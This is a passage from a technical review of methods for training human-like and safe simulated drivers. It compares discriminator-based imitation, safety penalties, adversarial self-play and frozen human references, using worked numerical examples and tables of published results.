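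The twelve participants were recruited through professional networks, so their answers can't show how common these views are, but they help explain why better recording technology alone may not produce better public data. Sandhaus and colleagues note that crash reports to American regulators consist of text and lack detailed data on movement. They suggest shared virtual platforms that reproduce crash-prone road situations without exposing a company's models. Developers could learn from these platforms which situations to test a discriminator on, but they would still need data on how people respond in those situations.

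### Putting crashes in the human class

Suppose a developer has obtained some crash records and adds them to the human examples that a discriminator trains on. If they make up a fraction λ of the human segments, the human frequency in the formula for the ideal score becomes

p_mix = (1 − λ) · p_ordinary + λ · p_crash

Suppose a hard swerve occurs in 1 of 100,000 ordinary segments and 1 of 5 crash segments. If crash segments make up 1% of the human examples, p_mix is about 0.002. A policy that swerves at the ordinary human rate would score 0.995 on each swerve. The discriminator no longer rejects swerves, but its reward pushes the policy to swerve in 0.2% of segments, 200 times the ordinary human rate.

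The developer could avoid this by weighting the crash segments according to how often they occur in real traffic. But if that is one in a million, they barely affect training, and their rarity is a problem again.

Making emergencies equally common in the human and policy data works better. If 1% of the human segments come from the moments before recorded crashes, the developer can start enough simulations from those same moments to supply 1% of the policy's segments. The score then depends mainly on how the policy responds.

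This leaves a bias in the responses, because a crash collection omits the drivers who avoided crashing. In the earlier example, 2 of 100 drivers freeze and hit a car that pulls out in front of them. Suppose the developer combines 100 such emergencies from ordinary recordings, all of which ended safely, with 100 from a crash collection, in which every driver froze. Half of the human examples now show freezing. If a policy freezes in 2% of these emergencies, as people do, the discriminator gives freezing a score of 0.96 and braking or swerving in time a score of 0.34. The reward therefore pushes the policy to freeze in half of all such emergencies.

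To restore the true proportions, each crash should count about one-fiftieth as much as each emergency that ended safely. To work out this weight, the developer needs to know how many drivers avoided a crash for each one who crashed. A collection of accident videos does not contain that information, but studies like SHRP2 can provide it because they record the same drivers' crashes, near-crashes and ordinary trips.

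The discriminator can also learn patterns from crash records that have nothing to do with drivers. If the crash trajectories come from video and the rest from sensors, the errors typical of video will appear only in the human class, and the discriminator may learn to treat them as a sign of human driving. The developer should therefore add similar errors to the policy's segments.

Crash recordings also need to end at the moment of impact. A car that goes from 15 m/s to a standstill in a tenth of a second decelerates at 150 m/s², about fifteen times what ordinary tyres can achieve. If the discriminator is trained on such moments as examples of human driving, it may accept braking that tyres could not produce in other situations.

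Even perfectly weighted crash records are hazardous for training an automated car's own policy, because a discriminator rewards whatever behaviour is in its human class. If people freeze in 2% of emergencies and the policy freezes in only 0.01%, an ideal discriminator would give freezing a score of 0.995. Under the original GAIL formula, the policy would then earn a reward of 5.3 for freezing, compared with about 0.7 for braking or swerving. A world model can learn from crashes without encouraging them, because a separate formula penalises the collisions it predicts.

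The developer could keep only responses that reduced the danger, such as the 234 that *RCG* labels as safe. A discriminator trained on those responses would favour good emergency driving, but it would falsely reject drivers who freeze. A traffic simulator must include those drivers, so the same discriminator can't be used both to encourage good emergency driving and to simulate traffic.

The developer must also keep some of the crashes out of training to test the resulting discriminator. Setting aside a third of the 144 crashes would provide 48 drivers for testing, counting one per crash. If the discriminator accepted half of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate would be about 36% to 64%.

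## Adding safety rewards and other models of human driving

Developers can teach a simulated driver what to avoid without relying on crash records, which are scarce. A simulator can detect a collision or road departure in any situation, recorded or not, and subtract reward for it. These penalties don't make the simulated driver behave like a person, so developers usually combine them with a model of human driving. For emergencies, the important question is how much that model contributes in situations the recordings don't cover.

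### Penalties on top of imitation

Bhattacharyya and colleagues keep the discriminator and add penalties to its reward, a method they call reward-augmented imitation learning (RAIL). A simulated car loses a fixed amount R at each time step in which it is in a collision or at least 10 centimetres off the road, and R/2 if it brakes harder than 3 m/s². When several penalties apply, only the largest counts. In a smoothed version, the off-road penalty starts to grow half a metre from the road edge and the braking penalty at 2 m/s², so the policy receives a partial penalty before the full one applies.

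RAIL reduced collisions, road departures and hard braking without losing accuracy. On the US Highway 101 recordings, it stayed closer to the recorded positions over 20 seconds than multi-car GAIL without penalties.

The braking penalty is harder to justify. Hard braking is often the right response to a pallet, and the single-car GAIL policy of Kuefler and colleagues already braked hard less often than people do. The penalty could even discourage the policy from braking to avoid a crash. At ten steps a second, two seconds of hard braking incur a total penalty of 10R. If the simulation ends on impact, a crash incurs a penalty of only R, plus the loss of any reward the policy would have received afterwards, so the policy might get a higher total reward by not braking.

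RAIL's reward also includes the discriminator's guesses about unrecorded situations. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) describes BC-SAC, a method from Waymo that uses imitation only where a recording exists. Its reward consists only of collision and off-road terms, and a network called the critic estimates how much future reward an action will bring. Training pushes the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly and, in recorded situations, also towards what the human did, so only the critic's estimates guide the policy elsewhere.

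Waymo's researchers trained BC-SAC on more than 100,000 miles of city driving and grouped the test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy groups, but in the hardest group BC-SAC had over 38% fewer safety events. BC-SAC also outperformed MGAIL, a relative of GAIL that trains with a discriminator, especially in the hardest scenes. But MGAIL imitates without safety penalties, so this comparison is better evidence of the value of penalties than of the quality of the discriminator.

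### Imitating ordinary traffic and practising hard scenarios

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, went further and built scenarios that have no human demonstration at all. Their method, Reinforcing Traffic Rules (RTR), comes from the self-driving company Waabi. It minimises

L = distance from the recorded paths + λ · infractions

where an infraction is a collision or a road departure and λ sets its cost. The first term applies only to 465 recorded motorway scenes of 20 seconds each. The second also applies to 167 constructed scenarios, in which a scripted car cuts in suddenly, brakes hard or causes some other difficulty. Safety engineers designed 25 families of such scenarios, and a program varied the positions, speeds and aggressiveness within each family.

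| Measure | Imitation alone | RTR |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in ordinary recorded scenes | 0.89% | 0.38% |
| Collisions in 166 held-out scenarios from the same families | 12.1% | 3.6% |
| Collisions in 84 scenarios from 11 unseen families | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| Distance from the recorded position after 5 seconds | 4.50 m | 5.16 m |

The result for unseen families is the most useful, because those scenarios involve new behaviour on new road layouts. It is also the least certain. If the rate counts scenarios, the difference is about six of the 84.

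When Zhang and colleagues trained only on recorded scenes in which the imitation policy had failed, the benefit did not carry over to the constructed scenarios, and ordinary driving got worse. Raising the share of constructed scenarios in training from 50% to 70% increased the position error from 5.16 to 6.10 metres and lowered collisions in the held-out scenarios only from 3.6% to 3.5%.

In a constructed scenario, braking, swerving and stopping in the lane all incur no penalty as long as nobody collides or leaves the road. The penalties therefore don't favor the response a person would choose, so any human-like behavior must carry over from what the network learned in ordinary traffic. No person has driven these scenarios, so we can't check how well it carries over or tell whether a collision rate of 3.6% is higher or lower than people's.

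### Practice against a teacher

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, and engineers can include only the dangers they think of. Self-play, in which a policy trains by driving among copies of itself, produces new situations automatically, but the copies tend to learn to cooperate and the traffic becomes uneventful. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Zhang, Biswas et al., 2024) keeps the traffic difficult by training two policies with different aims, a teacher and a student.

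1. The program takes the start of a recorded scene and picks some cars at random to be adversaries.
2. The teacher drives the adversaries and the student drives the rest. The teacher gains reward if the student's cars collide.
3. The program runs the scene again with the adversaries repeating their actions, and the teacher drives the student's cars. It loses reward if there is a collision this time.
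4. The student learns to avoid the collisions. Both policies also earn reward for staying close to the recorded traffic.

The teacher gains little from simply ramming another car, because it must show that the crash was avoidable. The teacher also has to find new difficulties as the student improves.

The test used over 100 hand-designed motorway scenarios, such as aggressive cut-ins and cars stopped on the shoulder. None of the policies in the table trained on them.

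| Training method | Collisions in the hard scenarios | Collisions in ordinary motorway scenes | Final position error in ordinary scenes (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 40.4% | 1.88% | 5.70 |
| Imitation with a collision penalty | 26.7% | 0.37% | 5.83 |
| Ordinary self-play with a hand-written reward | 13.7% | 0.99% | 20.2 |
| Imitation with adversarial scenes | 12.7% | 1.42% | 5.80 |
| Asymmetric self-play | 8.2% | 0.00% | 5.76 |

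With only a penalty added, the policy still had a collision rate of 26.7%, probably because ordinary scenes seldom bring it close enough to a crash to learn from one. Training the policy against the teacher reduced the rate to 8.2%, with almost no loss of accuracy in ordinary driving.

A low collision rate can also come from excessive caution. When Zhang and colleagues removed the requirement that the teacher be able to avoid the crash, collisions in the hard scenarios fell to 2.1%, lower than for any method in the table. But the student made unnecessary and extreme evasive manoeuvres in normal traffic and collided in 1.75% of ordinary scenes. The researchers also used the full method's teacher to create training data for complete automated driving systems. One system's collision rate in the hard scenarios fell from 52% to zero, but it also drove more cautiously, covering 35% less distance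 in ordinary motorway scenes.

The paper also proves a guarantee for ideal policies at equilibrium, where neither the teacher nor the student can improve alone. The student then fails a reasonably realistic, solvable scenario only if every solution is much less realistic than the crash. In practice, realism here means closeness to one recorded run. If the recorded driver went straight on, a wide swerve counts as unrealistic, so the student may crash without violating the guarantee. The teacher also controls only vehicles, so it can't teach the student how to handle a pallet.

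### Keeping self-play close to a frozen human model

Self-play can also start from ordinary rewards, with a fixed model of human driving to keep the result natural. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *SPACER*, use a traffic model trained on the Waymo Open Motion data. Every fifth of a second, this reference model gives a probability for each of 200 short movements a car could make. The policy chooses from the same 200 movements and receives the reward

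r = r_task + α · log π_ref(a | s)

where r_task covers reaching the destination, collisions and road departures, and π_ref(a | s) is the reference's probability for the chosen movement. Training also subtracts β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), which penalises differences between the policy's whole distribution of movements and the reference's.

The resulting policy scored 0.741 on Sim Agents realism, compared with 0.710 for self-play without a reference and 0.766 for the reference itself. Collision and off-road rates were nearly the same for self-play with and without the reference. The policy simulated traffic about nine times as fast as the reference, which is a practical reason to train it.

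Of the two human terms, only the divergence raised realism when added alone, from 0.70 to 0.73. Adding only the likelihood reward changed it to 0.69. An invented example shows why. At a junction, people go straight 40% of the time, turn left 35% and turn right 25%. A policy that maximises likelihood always goes straight, which earns log 0.4, or −0.92. It would earn more by avoiding junctions and following a queue, which has a probability of 0.95 and earns −0.05. The divergence is zero when the policy turns left and right as often as people do.

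*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* applies the same idea with only 30 minutes of human driving. The researchers trained a small policy on this data by behaviour cloning and froze it. They then trained a second policy through about 60 years of simulated self-play, penalising it for diverging from the first. The second policy received a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road.

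They then tested the policies among replayed road users in 10,000 unseen scenes. The anchored policy caused a collision in 0.7% of them, compared with 2.1% for self-play without an anchor and 1.6% for the traffic model SMART, which was trained on 52 days of driving. In a severity comparison, 2% of the collisions caused by an anchored policy involved a speed change above 15 mph, compared with 23% without an anchor. Anchored policies also took longer to arrive, 64 steps on average instead of 38, because they no longer rushed to collect the reward. But road departures rose from 0.6% to 1.4% with the anchor, and in the 200 hardest scenes the anchored policies still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases.

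Thirty minutes of driving is 200 nine-second scenes. If people swerve hard in 1 of 100,000 such scenes, the sample has a 0.2% chance of containing a hard swerve. The policy can learn following distances and giving way from the anchor, but it has to learn emergency manoeuvres from self-play. More data did not raise the realism score above 0.725.

The anchor may not reflect only human driving. It learned only from the path of the recording car in the Waymo data, and computers sometimes drove that car, according to Karnchanachari and colleagues. The replayed road users also cannot react, and the paper leaves open whether the results would hold with real drivers.

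### Likelihood compared with a discriminator's score

A likelihood is easier to interpret than a discriminator's score. It doesn't change as the policy trains, and it doesn't depend on how often the simulator presents a situation. The same is true of the probabilities from Hao and colleagues' frozen GAIL driver.

In situations the recordings don't cover, however, the likelihood is still a guess. The reference's probabilities must add up to 1 in every situation, even those unlike its training data, so it can produce a confident distribution with no relevant evidence. If its input omits the pallet, it will favour driving straight on. Its errors also persist, as they do in any frozen prior.

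Chang and colleagues have the policy choose from 200 movements drawn from clusters of recorded motion, which should rule out errors such as a three-metre sideways jump. But the clustering may also leave out the hardest real swerves, and the policy then could not make them.

The form of the divergence matters too. Suppose the reference gives a swerve a probability of 1 in a million, and the policy swerves half the time to avoid a pallet. *SPACER* averages the divergence over the policy's movements, which gives 6.2. The 30-minute method averages it over the reference's movements, which gives only 0.7. The 30-minute method therefore leaves more room for a necessary swerve, but it leaves just as much room for an absurd manoeuvre with the same probability.

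The experimental evidence on frozen references is mixed. Zhang and colleagues modified RTR to use divergence from a frozen imitation policy instead of comparison with recorded paths. Position error rose from about 5 metres to between 15 and 26, though some of this increase is expected because RTR trains directly on distance from the recorded paths. Collisions in the hard scenarios went from 3.6% to about 5%, a difference within the uncertainty. In *SPACER*, by contrast, a policy trained with a weak reference scored 0.732 for realism, although the reference itself scored only 0.636. This suggests that the reference mainly shapes ordinary habits and its exact probabilities matter less.

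None of these experiments compares a likelihood with a discriminator on real emergencies, so there is no evidence yet that likelihood is more reliable there.

### Moving to a city without recordings

A new city is a milder kind of unfamiliar situation, and researchers can test policies on it because recordings from the city exist even if training doesn't use them. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* starts with a policy cloned from driving in Boston and adapts it to Singapore, where people drive on the left. The method uses Singapore's map, speed limits and typical traffic density to create scenes for self-play. It rewards reaching the destination and penalises collisions, road departures and divergence from the Boston policy.

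Without adaptation, the Boston policy reached its destination in 42% of the Singapore scenes. Adapted versions succeeded in 87% to 94%, depending on which stage of training the researchers chose, and realism rose from 0.680 to between 0.757 and 0.770. Off-road failures fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and collision failures fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

Self-play in Singapore without the Boston policy also achieved near-perfect success, but with lower realism. Self-play in Boston alone helped much less. So the policy learned where to drive from the local map, and the human driving style it learned from the Boston recordings partly carried over to Singapore. Adding demonstrations from 3,200 Singapore scenes improved the results only modestly further.

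This is encouraging evidence that a human prior can remain useful in a new place, even when some of its habits are wrong there. In the reverse direction, the unadapted policy from Singapore kept left in Boston and hit an oncoming car, while the adapted policy kept right. But a map doesn't show how local drivers respond to a pallet or negotiate a tight merge, and the paper lists local conventions as a limitation. Every vehicle in the main tests also used the same policy, so the results do not establish that the policy can share the road with people in Singapore.

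### A discriminator that scores outcomes

In *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a generator proposes several plans for an automated car. A network called the discriminator gives each plan a score between 0 and 1, which does not measure how human-like the plan is, and the car follows the plan with the best score.

To train the discriminator, the program runs several simulated drives from the same starting point. It raises the scores of plans from drives that turned out better than the group's average and lowers the scores of the others. The safety reward depends on the shortest time to collision during the drive. A second reward is highest when the car travels 5% to 10% farther than the recorded driver did.

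Such a score rates emergencies differently than a GAIL discriminator does. A driver who freezes and hits a car gets a low score, even though some people freeze. A successful swerve around the pallet gets a high score even with no recorded example, provided the simulation includes the pallet and models the car's motion correctly.

The generator still has to propose the swerve. It learned by imitating about 50,000 hours of driving, which may contain few emergency swerves. Gao and colleagues then train it on improved versions of its own plans, but these change only the speed along the path. This can teach the generator to brake earlier, but not to steer around an obstacle in a new way.

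In 512 risky clips, collisions fell from 53.3% with a comparable planner trained by imitation to 23.4%, and collisions that were the car's fault fell from 26.4% to 9.2%. The researchers chose clips where their imitation-trained generator ran a high risk of collision, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to normal driving, and the selection may have disadvantaged the comparable planner. On a separate set of 256 clips in a different simulator, collisions fell similarly, from 50.9% to 25.0%.

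### Whether penalties distort human behaviour

One objection to all these methods is that people do crash, brake hard and leave the road, so a policy trained to avoid such events no longer drives like a person. There is good evidence that hand-written rewards can have this effect when used without imitation. In the RTR experiments, policies trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to slow down. Zhang and colleagues also used each traffic model to generate training data for a separate network that predicts real traffic. The network's error was 15.42 metres with data from reinforcement learning alone, 1.75 metres with imitation alone and 1.58 metres with RTR, which combines the two. Penalties alone therefore distorted the traffic badly, but adding them to imitation made the traffic slightly more useful as training data.

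*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) is a partial counterexample, as it reports naturalistic driving from 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play without human data. The policy also performed well among recorded human drivers, though this doesn't show that it drives like a person. According to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, the self-play result required nine individually tuned reward terms and randomised training conditions.

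The amount of distortion depends on what the penalties cover, as the earlier example of a car that pulls out in front of 100 drivers shows. With a perfect human reference and a divergence of the kind used in *SPACER*, training reweights the drivers' responses by the formula given for an adversary, with exp(−penalty/τ) in place of exp(danger/τ). The table uses a crash penalty of 3τ. Its last row adds a hard-braking penalty half that size, the same proportion as in RAIL.

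| Driver | Brakes | Swerves | Freezes and crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Policy with a crash penalty | 61% | 39% | 0.1% |
| Policy with crash and braking penalties | 26% | 74% | 0.2% |

A crash penalty alone barely changes the balance between braking and swerving, but it makes crashes about twenty times too rare. The developer of an automated car wants fewer crashes, but someone who simulates traffic to estimate a crash rate would need to restore the missing failures from crash data or a model of human limits. The braking penalty suits neither purpose, because it suppresses the most common human response to the emergency.

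Each option therefore suits some uses of a driving prior better than others.

| Option | Simulating traffic | Training an automated car | Generating hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with penalties (RAIL, BC-SAC, RTR) | Suits ordinary traffic, but makes crashes too rare | Suitable if necessary hard braking carries no penalty | Can control the surrounding cars, but an adversary needs a reward for danger |
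| Practice against a teacher (asymmetric self-play) | Suitable if the student does not become too cautious | Suitable, with the same check for caution | The teacher can create dangers that a good driver could avoid |
| Self-play with a frozen human reference (*SPACER*, the 30-minute anchor, new cities) | Suits reactive everyday traffic, but emergency responses remain unverified | Helps the car follow human conventions, while penalties provide the safety | Can restrain an adversary, but only as reliably as the reference judges rare manoeuvres |
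| Scoring outcomes (RAD-2) | Unsuitable, because it removes human mistakes | Suitable if the generator proposes a safe plan | Cannot judge whether an adversary is natural |
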